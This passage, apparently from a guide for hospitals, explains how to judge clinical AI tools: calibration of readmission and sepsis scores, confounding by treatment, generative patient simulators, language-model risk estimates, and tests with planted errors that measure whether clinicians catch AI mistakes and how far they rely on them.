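| Flagged | 108 | 164 | 272 |
| Not flagged | 72 | 656 | 728 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Of the 272 flagged patients, 108 (40%) return. The other 164 would have stayed at home even without a nurse visit. Among the 728 patients below the threshold, 72 return, so a doctor who reads "not flagged" as "safe" will be wrong about one in ten of them.

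The 40% also depends on how common readmission is. If only 90 patients in 1,000 were readmitted, a model with the same sensitivity and specificity would flag 236 patients, of whom 54 (23%) would be readmitted. A buyer therefore can't assume that the share of correct alerts a supplier reports will hold locally, even if the model ranks patients equally well in both places.

Setting the threshold means deciding how to use nurses' time. Among patients who score exactly 30%, the hospital makes seven unneeded visits for every three to patients who would return. If it has more nurses, it can lower the threshold and find more of the 72 missed patients, but it will also make more unneeded visits. This reasoning only works if about 30% of patients who score 30% would return.

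### Finding out whether 32% means 32%

To test that, the hospital can take 200 patients with scores near 32%. If the score is right, about 64 should return, and chance would rarely put the count below 51 or above 77. If 44 return, the observed rate is 22%, and the score overstates these patients' risk by 10 percentage points.

No explanation of a single case would reveal this, because each of the 200 patients could have correct, recent inputs and a faithful attribution chart.

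Suppliers often report one figure for calibration. *Before the Clinic* (2025) describes a common one, expected calibration error, which sorts patients into groups by predicted risk and averages the gaps between prediction and outcome:

ECE = Σ (n_g / N) × |average predicted risk − observed rate|

Here n_g is the number of patients in a group and N is the total. The 200 patients might belong to a set of 2,000 discharges like this:

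| Average score | Patients | Returned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,456 | 144 (10%) | 0 points |
| 32% | 200 | 44 (22%) | 10 points |
| 50% | 344 | 172 (50%) | 0 points |

The score is badly wrong for patients just above the threshold, where the score determines who gets a visit, but two common summary figures don't show this. The expected calibration error is only about 1 point, because 90% of the patients are in groups with accurate scores. The ratio of observed to expected events is 360 to 382, or 0.94, which also looks good. The hospital should ask for the whole table, with the number of patients in each row, and for separate tables for groups such as patients over 80.

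Recalibration can correct the percentages without rebuilding the model. The usual method, Platt scaling, takes the sum z that the model converts into a probability and fits two numbers, a and b, to local outcomes:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × z)))

The number a shifts all the risks up or down, and b spreads them out or pulls them together. The order of the patients stays the same as long as b is positive. In the example above, any shift large enough to correct the middle group would make the correct scores around 50% wrong. Isotonic regression is more flexible and can adjust one part of the scale at a time, but it needs more patients.

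Recalibration can also change which patients reach the threshold. If the invented patient's 32% becomes 22%, the patient drops off the list for nurse visits unless the hospital lowers the threshold. The hospital might decide that patients at 22% don't need a visit, but it should make that decision before the software is updated.

### When clinicians can improve on a score

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema this evening, when he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. For the invented patient, having nobody at home could be such a fact. It is not among the inputs, it plausibly affects readmission, and the doctor can find out by asking.

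Most reasons for overriding a score are weaker than the classic broken-leg example, in which the clinician knows a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. A doctor who raises the 32% estimate because "the kidneys are bad" counts the creatinine twice, since the formula has already added 6 points for it. A doctor who lowers the estimate because the patient looks well may be right, but may also be swayed by the last patient who looked well and stayed at home.

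*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas in 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and clinicians were clearly better in 6% to 16%. These studies are old, and most compared clinicians with formulas rather than testing clinicians who adjust a formula's result. They still give good reason to ask for evidence that such adjustments help.

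A hospital can collect that evidence in a trial run before the nurse visits begin. Suppose doctors take 40 patients off the list of 272 and replace them with 40 from below the threshold. If the doctors know nothing useful beyond the score, about 16 of the patients they remove will return, compared with about 4 of those they add. The list will then contain 96 of the 180 patients who return instead of 108, and its sensitivity will fall from 60% to 53%. If the doctors do know something important, 4 of the removed patients and 16 of the added ones might return instead, which would raise sensitivity to 67%.

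The module should therefore let the doctor record a reason with each override. The developer might add a fact such as "lives alone, no carer" to the model. If the doctor writes only "clinical judgement", the committee has nothing to test, although the doctor may still be right.

### Treatment that lowers the risk being predicted

In the 1990s, an American research project trained several models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. One model learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. This pattern was real in the data because doctors usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their death rate below that of other patients. If a hospital had sent these patients home because of the prediction, they would have missed the treatment that lowered their death rate.

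Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the case in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers judged it too risky to use on patients. They had found the asthma rule in a different model that people could read, and they could not tell what similar rules the network contained.

The 2015 paper offers an alternative, a generalised additive model. It gives each input its own curve, adds the values from the curves and converts the total into a probability:

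z = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(blood pressure) + …

The paper's model also includes some pairs of inputs. A clinician can look at each curve separately and see that asthma lowers the predicted risk. On data from about 14,000 pneumonia patients, the model ranked patients by risk about as well as more complex models did.

The case for interpretable models is stronger if a committee reviews them before purchase than if it depends on a doctor inspecting the formula during a discharge. A committee can read the curves once and has time to ask why asthma appears to be protective, though it still needs someone who knows how the hospitals treated these patients. Deleting the asthma curve doesn't fully solve the problem. The data contain few patients with asthma who went without intensive care, so nobody can learn from them what the risk would be without that care.

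The readmission score can develop the same fault after it goes into use. If nurse visits prevent a quarter of the readmissions among the 272 flagged patients, 81 return instead of 108, and the observed rate drops from 40% to 30%. If a developer retrains the model on these records, it will give similar patients lower scores. Some will then fall below the threshold and not get the visits that would have lowered their risk. The specification should state whether the percentage means the risk with or without a visit, and the hospital should record who received one.

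Mukundan and colleagues point out that a model can predict outcomes accurately even if no one has shown that using its scores to allocate help improves those outcomes. A patient with a 60% risk because of end-stage heart disease may return to hospital whatever the nurse does, while a patient with a 25% risk and muddled prescriptions might stay at home if a nurse visits. The "intended action" line therefore needs its own evidence, ideally from a trial of the visits.

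### Inputs that record a suspicion: the Epic Sepsis Model

A score can also look accurate because clinicians have already recognised the problem. Epic released a model in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Its inputs included antibiotics, but a doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a score that rises afterwards gives that doctor little new information.

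Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports that the model produced alerts for 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received timely antibiotics. Its area under the curve was 0.63, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect ranking.

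Epic had reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset by when clinicians intervened, such as by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, a researcher on the team, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that did not suit hospitals or patients.

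Many hospitals no longer use that model. Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. They set the threshold in each system so that it caught 60% of sepsis cases.

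| | Version 1, Michigan, 2018–2019 | Version 1, four systems | Version 2, four systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve | 0.63 | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (set in advance) | 60% (set in advance) |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version is clearly better, and the study also tested how much its performance depended on inputs that record clinicians' suspicion of sepsis. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the area under the curve fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. A buyer can ask for the same test of any warning score. The test remains relevant because the second version's inputs still include medication and procedures, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*.

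The threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at one health system and 37 at another, so a doctor who moves between hospitals can't assume that a high score at one is high at the next. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model's first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

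The time horizon also changes the results. Over a whole hospital stay, between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by version 2 had sepsis. A nurse who checks each alert for sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to assess 21 to 35 alerts to find one case. Both figures are correct, but the second is closer to a nurse's experience on a ward.

Version 2 also has an input whose absence should block a score. The developer advises against using scores from the first hour if there is no blood count yet. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases met the criteria within that hour and without a blood count, so the model had no usable score for them. Clinicians could mistake an empty box for reassurance, so displaying "No score: blood count missing" would be safer.

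As of August 2025, 95 organisations used version 2 but more than 100 still used version 1, so the screen should also show the version number.

### Forecasts from simulated records

Some newer models produce many forecasts at once by generating possible futures for a patient. Epic's model, Curiosity (formerly Comet), treats diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and the passage of time as tokens. Given a patient's record, it generates the next event, adds it to the record and repeats, much as a language model writes text. Waxler, Blazek and colleagues trained it on the records of 118 million patients (*Generative Medical Event Models Improve with Scale*, 2025).

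The software simulates many future timelines for the same patient and counts those that contain the event. If 19 of 60 timelines include a readmission, the estimated risk is about 32%.

Random sampling adds an error that a conventional formula doesn't have. With 60 timelines, a patient whose risk under the model is 32% could easily get a score from 20% to 44%. About a third of repeat runs would put this patient below the 30% threshold, even with no change in the record. Reducing the error to 3 percentage points either way would take more than 900 timelines.

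Waxler and colleagues found that performance in several tasks began to level off at around 64 timelines. But they measured performance across thousands of patients, and a model can rank a large group well even when an individual patient's score is unstable. Rare events are even harder to score, and *Efficient Generative Prediction for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of an event that affects 1 patient in 10,000. With 100 timelines, the usual method fails more than 90% of the time to give a higher score to a patient with ten times the average risk. The paper proposes ways to calculate continuous scores instead.

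The early results are otherwise good. On 10,000 discharges, Curiosity's largest version predicted 30-day readmission with an area under the curve of 0.770, against 0.717 for the best model trained only for that task. Its predictions of how many visits and admissions patients would have in a year were well calibrated, but Waxler and colleagues did not examine calibration in particular groups of patients. *High-Fidelity Longitudinal Patient Simulation Using Real-World Data* (2026) reports ratios of observed to expected events close to 1 for another simulator, without recalibration, though a ratio near 1 can hide errors at some levels of risk.

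Twenty organisations were validating Epic's Curiosity model in August 2026, and Epic plans to build it into its record software in March 2027, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). Epic says it will evaluate the model case by case before daily use. A hospital can ask for local calibration for each outcome it plans to display, because a model that predicts readmission well may not predict strokes well.

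The clinician also needs to know what data the model used. The published version used coded events rather than notes, and many patients' histories were too long for it to process in full. It grouped laboratory values into ranges, which can hide small changes. It had no records of care at hospitals outside the shared database, so a patient treated elsewhere may look healthier than they are. *Medical world models* (2026) notes more generally that recorded futures reflect how hospitals observe patients as well as what happens in their bodies.

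Waxler and colleagues suggest that clinicians can study individual simulated timelines to understand a prediction. This may help researchers spot impossible sequences, but a clinician at the bedside could be misled by a vivid timeline in which the patient returns on day 12 with fluid on the lungs, since 41 of the 60 timelines contain no readmission. If the product shows any timelines, it should show beside them how many of the 60 contain a readmission.

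A hospital should let clinicians compare treatments by simulation only if the developer has checked the simulated effects against trials. *TWICE* (2026) warns that a model trained on records may predict lower blood pressure after a vasopressor, a drug that raises it. The problem is the same as in the asthma example. Doctors give vasopressors to patients whose pressure is falling, so the drug and low pressure appear together in the records.

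### Language models that state a probability

A general language model can also estimate a risk from a patient's notes. Researchers often ask the model a question with fixed answers, such as "dies" or "survives", and read the probability it gives to each. This is the probability of a word in a text, and the method does not guarantee that it matches how often patients die.

Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *MedJev*, tested a medical model of this type on records from a Boston hospital. It ranked patients by their risk of dying in hospital very well, with an area under the curve of 0.926, but its average predicted risk was 31.2%, when only 2.6% of the patients died. It ranked patients by their risk of 30-day readmission about as well as conventional models did (0.671 against 0.684 for the best), but its predicted risks were off by 27 percentage points on average.

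Platt scaling reduced the readmission error to about 2 points and the mortality error to less than 1 point. Lee and colleagues report that 50 to 200 local patients with known outcomes are enough for a large improvement. That seems optimistic for mortality. At a death rate of 2.6%, 50 patients include one or two deaths. With a sample that size, the remaining error was about 3 points, which is larger than the average risk. A hospital should count the events in its sample as well as the patients.

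The wording of the prompt can change the results just as much. In *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked a model which cancer patients would die within 90 days of leaving hospital. It predicted death for 69% of them with one wording and 36% with another, while 16% actually died. Adding five example patients with their outcomes lowered the figure to 18%, but the model then ranked patients by risk less accurately, and it predicted death more often when more of the example patients had died.

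The examples also raised accuracy from 75% to 83%, which is still below the 84% that would have come from predicting that everyone would survive. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure for uncommon events, though a supplier could present the increase as an improvement. Zhan and colleagues conclude that the raw scores should not be used as probabilities and that any clinical use would need local calibration.

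Both studies used fairly small models, and larger ones may do better. *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, which compared a language model with intensive care specialists, found limited but acceptable agreement between the model's estimates and the outcomes. The model tended to overestimate risk slightly in later phases. It wrongly rated patients as low-risk less often than the specialists did, but only because it rated fewer patients as low-risk overall. A hospital could get the same effect from any score by lowering the threshold below which patients count as low-risk.

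A contract for a language model that produces risk estimates should treat the prompt as part of the model. If the supplier changes the prompt's wording or examples, or the underlying model, the old calibration no longer applies. A safer design has the language model collect the inputs and a separate, fixed model calculate the risk, so that the clinician can check each input. *Language Models as Interfaces, Not Oracles* (2026) tested a system of this kind for appendicitis in children. The system ranked patients very well, but in one group a raw score of 50% corresponded to a real risk of about 5%, so the separate model also needs local recalibration.

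### Splitting a sentence that mixes fact and forecast

A module can combine a summary and a risk prediction in one sentence, such as "Creatinine has risen to 160, suggesting worsening kidney function, so the patient is likely to be readmitted and needs an early nurse visit." A single source link at the end might open the laboratory result. That result supports only the claim that creatinine has risen to 160, but a busy doctor could take it as support for the whole sentence.

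| Part | Kind of statement | What would show that it is wrong | Who reviews it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Creatinine has risen to 160" | Fact | Two dated laboratory results | Clinician, in seconds |
| "suggesting worsening kidney function" | Inference | A repeat test, an examination, another cause for the rise | Clinician, using judgement |
| "likely to be readmitted" | Forecast | Wrong inputs, or outcomes for a group of similar patients | Clinician for the inputs, committee for the calibration |
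| "so" | Claim about cause | Evidence that kidney function, rather than something associated with it, leads to readmission | Committee. The software should leave it out by default |
| "needs an early nurse visit" | Recommendation | Evidence that visits don't help such patients, or the patient's refusal | Committee for the policy, clinician for the patient |

*How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities than people do to words such as "likely" and "unlikely". A model given a nurse's note that includes "readmission unlikely" may therefore assign a higher risk than the nurse meant. The specification can require a number from the validated score wherever the text contains a forecast, and forbid the summariser from producing its own risk estimate.

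The module could then print four separate lines:

- **Recorded:** creatinine 110 µmol/L on 12 November, 160 on 27 January. A new result is pending.
- **Interpretation, not stated in any note:** kidney function may be getting worse.
- **Forecast:** 32% risk of unplanned readmission within 30 days, using the result of 27 January. Of patients with similar scores here, 22% returned.
- **Hospital policy:** offer a nurse visit at 30% or more.

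Separate lines also make corrections easier. If the new creatinine result is normal, the doctor has to update the first line, delete the second and have the software recalculate the third, which drops to 26%. In the original sentence, a doctor might change "160" to the new value and leave "likely to be readmitted" in place, even though the calculation behind it had changed.

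## Testing whether clinicians catch errors

To test whether source links, dates and separate lines help clinicians notice errors, a hospital can give clinicians realistic outputs, some with planted errors, and count how many of the errors they catch. Suppliers more often report trust, satisfaction or average accuracy, which can all be high even if clinicians miss most of the module's errors.

### Approval, trust and average accuracy

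Joshua Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care physicians each worked through 18 messages with draft replies, and four of the drafts contained errors. According to epocrates, 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe and 80% agreed that they reduced mental workload. But the physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to address the errors adequately. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply with an error.

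A physician who misses an error in a draft has no reason to rate it as unsafe, so physicians can easily give high safety ratings to drafts that contain errors.

Measures of trust have the same problem. Of the 57 studies in Strong and colleagues' review that measured trust, 41 asked clinicians to rate their own trust, 17 observed what clinicians did, and only six compared clinicians' reliance on the AI with whether it was right. Twenty-eight of the 57 found that trust or willingness to use the AI increased, which is an improvement only if clinicians had trusted it too little before.

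Average accuracy is more objective, but a doctor who doesn't check the summaries can score higher on it than one who does. Suppose 5 of 100 summaries contain a serious error. A doctor who signs all 100 without reading them is right 95 times. A doctor who catches 4 of the 5 errors but wrongly changes 6 correct summaries is right 93 times.

Usability testing doesn't show whether clinicians catch errors. In *AI in the hands of imperfect users*, Kostick-Quenet and Gerke (2022) describe the usual method, in which a few evaluators judge an interface against general principles such as ease of navigation. They argue that developers should also test how the intended users rely on a tool in realistic conditions.

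### A test with planted errors

For the summariser at the invented patient's hospital, a test could work like this:

1. Staff choose 40 records that resemble the ward's usual patients and generate a summary of each in a copy of the record system.
2. Two clinicians correct the summaries until they find nothing wrong.
3. The testers plant one serious error in each of ten summaries, using five types of error twice each.
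4. Twenty other clinicians review all 40 summaries, 20 with source links and 20 without. The testers vary which summaries have links, so that each one appears equally often in both versions.
5. The clinicians get the time they would have on the ward, say three minutes per summary, in two one-hour sessions.
6. The software records every edit and the time each review takes.

Testing in a copy of the record system keeps planted errors away from real patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes a similar setup, an isolated inbox for testing message tools.

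The second step is necessary because generated text already contains errors. If the testers overlook one and a clinician corrects it, the test will count the correction as wrongly rejecting a correct summary.

Planting errors saves a lot of time. If one summary in 20 has a serious error, clinicians would have to review 4,000 ordinary summaries to get 200 chances to catch one. In the test with planted errors, they get 200 chances from 800 reviews. Testers can also leave out trivial errors, which are common. Asgari and colleagues classed only 44% of the hallucinations they found as significant, according to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study at a Japanese hospital, 10 of 19 hallucinations were major.

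The hospital can't take the mix of errors for its test from published audits, because the mix varies widely between them. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors that Fox and colleagues found, but 54% to 86% of those in other audits. The hospital should first check a sample of its own module's summaries to see which errors occur and how often, and then report the test results for each type of error separately. The table of errors from its specification lists most of the types. *Artificial Intelligence–Mediated Discharge Document for Accessible Health Care (AIM-HEALTH)*, a study protocol, adds some that are easy to forget, such as contradictions between two parts of the same document and simplified wording that makes an instruction unsafe.

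In this test a quarter of the summaries contain a serious error, probably far more than in practice. A clinician who has found three errors in an hour will look harder for a fourth, so the test is likely to overstate how many errors clinicians catch on the ward. Starting each session with a run of correct summaries would help reduce this effect. The clinicians should know that an AI wrote the summaries and that it can make mistakes, as they would in practice, but not how many errors to expect.

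These invented results show what the hospital might learn:

| Result | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug status caught ("held" became "stopped") | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Overstated finding caught ("possible reaction" became "allergy") | 8 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Wrong dose or value caught | 12 of 20 | 17 of 20 |
| Old medicine shown as current caught | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Missing allergy caught | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
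| **All planted errors caught** | **40 of 100** | **60 of 100** |
| Correct summaries wrongly changed | 15 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| Average time per summary | 2.0 minutes | 2.6 minutes |

The links raise the share of errors caught by 20 percentage points. If every review were independent, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way. The real margin may be wider because the same ten errors recur throughout the test. The results for individual error types are even less precise, with only 20 reviews in each cell. Still, the hospital could reasonably conclude that links don't solve the problem of missing allergies.

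The last two rows show the drawbacks of the links. In 1,000 real summaries with 50 serious errors, the links would help clinicians catch 30 errors instead of 20. But clinicians would also spend ten more hours on reviews and wrongly change about 95 correct summaries instead of 48. Some of those changes would be harmless rewording, but others might delete a true diagnosis, so the testers should record what each change did.

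Clinicians who know a patient can correct a summary from memory, so the hospital should run the test with clinicians who don't know the patients. It could also add a group that works from the record without a summary, to learn whether the summaries help at all as well as whether links improve them.

A separate test can show how well the module handles errors in its source material. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested whether two AI scribes copied interpreter errors into their notes, using 20 errors scripted into five simulated consultations. A hospital could run a similar test by adding an outdated "no known allergies" entry to a test record and checking whether the module repeats it.

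No published study seems to have planted errors in summaries of patient records and counted how many of them clinicians caught. *From authoring to editing*, a paper on training junior doctors to use AI scribes, points out that relying on a human reviewer assumes that the reviewer is good at the task and actually does it. It adds that published evidence addresses neither assumption.

Apart from the study of patient messages, the closest evidence comes from consultation notes. MedStar Health's *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare* describes a simulation in which physicians edited 44 draft notes from two AI scribes. The researchers found 127 errors in 31 of the notes, most often omissions, and physicians needed almost four and a half minutes to correct each note.

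Evidence from notes produced by speech recognition is also encouraging. *For the record*, a review of voice technology, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in these notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which are easier to catch than a plausible error in a summary.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

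Clinicians reviewing a summary usually have no answer of their own to compare with it. When they do, for example because they have already made a diagnosis, testers can measure how they respond to disagreement with the AI. Two measures look only at decisions where the AI's advice could make a difference:

- **Relative AI reliance** is the share of decisions in which the clinician switches to the AI's answer, out of those in which the clinician was wrong at first and the AI was right.
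- **Relative self-reliance** is the share in which the clinician keeps their own answer, out of those in which the clinician was right at first and the AI was wrong.

A clinician whose reliance on the AI is perfectly appropriate would score 100% on both measures. One who always copies the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and one who always ignores it scores the reverse.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) used both measures to test CORA, a system that answers dermatology questions and cites passages from guidelines and a textbook. Each of 46 physicians answered 16 multiple-choice questions, making 736 decisions. For each question, they first chose an answer unaided. They then saw CORA's answer with its cited passages, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own.

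Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. The published counts imply this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| | CORA right | CORA wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Physician right at first | 473 | 48 |
| Physician wrong at first | 171 | 44 |

In the 171 decisions where only CORA was right, physicians switched to its answer 110 times. In the 48 where only the physician was right, they kept their own answer 31 times:

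relative AI reliance = 110 / 171 = 64.3%

relative self-reliance = 31 / 48 = 64.6%

The physicians gave up a correct answer in about a third of the cases where CORA's output contradicted it. They also rejected about a third of the corrections they needed, so they were not following CORA blindly.

CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions (87.5%), while the physicians were right in 82.6%. They would have done better by copying every one of CORA's answers, but their relative self-reliance would then have been zero. The gap was larger in a randomised trial of 50 physicians, which Sánchez (2026) reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Physicians with access to GPT-4 had a median diagnostic reasoning score of 76%, compared with 74% for those without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

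These results could support an argument for removing the clinician, at least for exam-style questions where the AI is usually right. But a hospital that keeps a clinician to catch errors needs to know how often the clinician catches them, which the average doesn't measure.

The size of the problem also depends on the denominator, and a supplier could quote either of two percentages from the CORA study. Physicians changed 23 correct answers to wrong ones, which is 3% of all 736 decisions. In six of these cases CORA had agreed with the correct answer, so its advice doesn't explain the change. In the other 17 CORA's answer was wrong, and these make up 35% of the 48 cases in which the physician's first answer was correct and CORA's was wrong.

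### When a citation seems to support a wrong answer

The results changed sharply when Chanda and colleagues divided the decisions by whether the physician thought that at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer:

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

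When a citation seemed to support a wrong answer, physicians abandoned their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. Chanda and colleagues suggest that physicians did not reliably notice when a passage was on the right topic but did not establish the answer.

Switching to CORA's answer was still sensible. When the physician saw support and only one of the two was right, CORA was right in 121 of 144 decisions. Physicians may have been too cautious when they saw no support, because CORA was right in 50 of those 75 disagreements and they adopted its answer only 17 times. Switching will still be wrong for some patients, though, and a citation that appears supportive makes those errors harder to catch.

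The study can't establish that citations caused the physicians to switch their answers, because the researchers didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Physicians judged the support themselves after seeing CORA's answer, and those who already doubted their own answers may have been more inclined both to see support and to switch. The groups were also small, and with 23 decisions, the 34.8% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. Chanda and colleagues cite another study in which people without expertise trusted AI answers more when citations accompanied them, even when the researchers had picked the citations at random.

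A proposed experiment would settle the question by pairing correct and incorrect answers with passages that establish the answer, passages that only share its topic, passages that contradict it, or no passages at all. A hospital could adapt this for summaries by showing clinicians one that wrongly says "apixaban stopped". One group would get a link to the note that says "held", a second group would get a link to a passage that mentions apixaban but not its status, and a third would get no link. If the second group accepts the error more often than the third, poor links are worse than no links.

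The results may be less worrying for summaries than for medical questions. A doctor who clicks through to "held, restart tomorrow" can see that it contradicts the summary, while judging whether a textbook passage establishes a diagnosis takes expertise. However, the CORA study required physicians to judge every passage before continuing, which few clinicians would do on a ward.

### Measuring reliance on a risk score

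Nobody knows the right answer for an individual readmission risk, so neither of the two reliance measures works for it. Testers can instead measure how far the score moves a doctor's own estimate. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, describe a standard measure called the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate)

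Suppose a doctor puts the invented patient's risk at 20%, sees the module's 32% and settles on 29%. The doctor has moved 9 of the 12 percentage points towards the score, so the weight is 9 / 12 = 0.75. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the score, and 1 means the doctor adopted it completely. According to Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards advice, and family doctors in one study of cancer risk moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate. The weight is undefined when the doctor's first estimate equals the score.

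A hospital could use this to test whether doctors take into account the date beside a creatinine result. Half the doctors would see a result dated this morning, and the other half would see the same value dated six weeks ago. If both groups give the risk score the same weight, and the same small share of each asks for a repeat test, the date isn't affecting their decisions and the screen may need a clearer warning.

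### What trials of wrong advice have found

Hospitals often rely on training to prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

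Physicians who received recommendations with errors planted in three of their six cases scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who received recommendations without planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the first group did as well as the second on the three unaltered cases, they would have averaged only about 62% on the altered ones. Consulting the recommendations was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The planted errors therefore probably had a larger effect on the physicians who consulted them.

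As Sánchez points out, every participant had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether training helps. Untrained physicians might have done even worse. But a hospital can't assume that its clinicians can catch errors just because they have taken a course.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest drops. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast imaging findings, while seeing suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

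| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group, which had only five members, got most of these cases wrong. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists did not read the mammograms without AI as well, so nobody knows how many of the 12 they would have rated correctly on their own. The AI's suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the result.

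An AI that is usually right can help clinicians overall, even if its wrong advice can mislead them. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Sánchez also reviews, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women when screening with AI support, compared with 5.0 with standard reading.

Dratsch and colleagues studied wrong suggestions, but an AI can also mislead by failing to flag something, as a summary does when it leaves out an allergy. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small and included unusually many AI errors, but it is a good reason for a hospital to include omissions in its test.

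Time pressure may affect the size of clinicians' errors more than their frequency. Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's predictions. Wrong AI advice led the experts to overturn a correct first judgement at a rate of about 7%, in line with the 6% to 11% found in other medical fields. A time limit on half the images did not make this more frequent, but the wrong estimates were further from the truth. A test without a time limit could therefore make errors look less serious than they would be on a busy ward.

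Some of this behaviour is not specific to AI. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that wants to know whether AI summaries make its doctors less careful could therefore plant the same errors in summaries attributed to a colleague, for comparison.

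*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that physicians were copying the AI's assessments. The researchers could not tell which physicians' notes came from consultations that had the chatbot's help, either overall or in sections such as diagnosis and treatment. This is reassuring about wholesale copying, but a comparison of all the notes could easily miss a few cases in which a physician accepted a wrong suggestion. A test with planted errors would find such cases.

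### Remedies and what they cost

A clinician who commits to an answer before seeing the AI's has a judgement of their own to defend. Strong and colleagues recommend designs that encourage clinicians to commit first, but this gives limited protection against the AI's errors. Every physician in the CORA study answered first, and they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. In Rosbach and colleagues' experiment, the AI's prediction influenced experts' final estimates almost as much as their own earlier judgements did.

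Making a judgment before seeing the AI's output takes longer for a summary than for a risk score. A doctor can write down a rough readmission risk in a few seconds, but would have to read the whole record to decide what a summary should contain.

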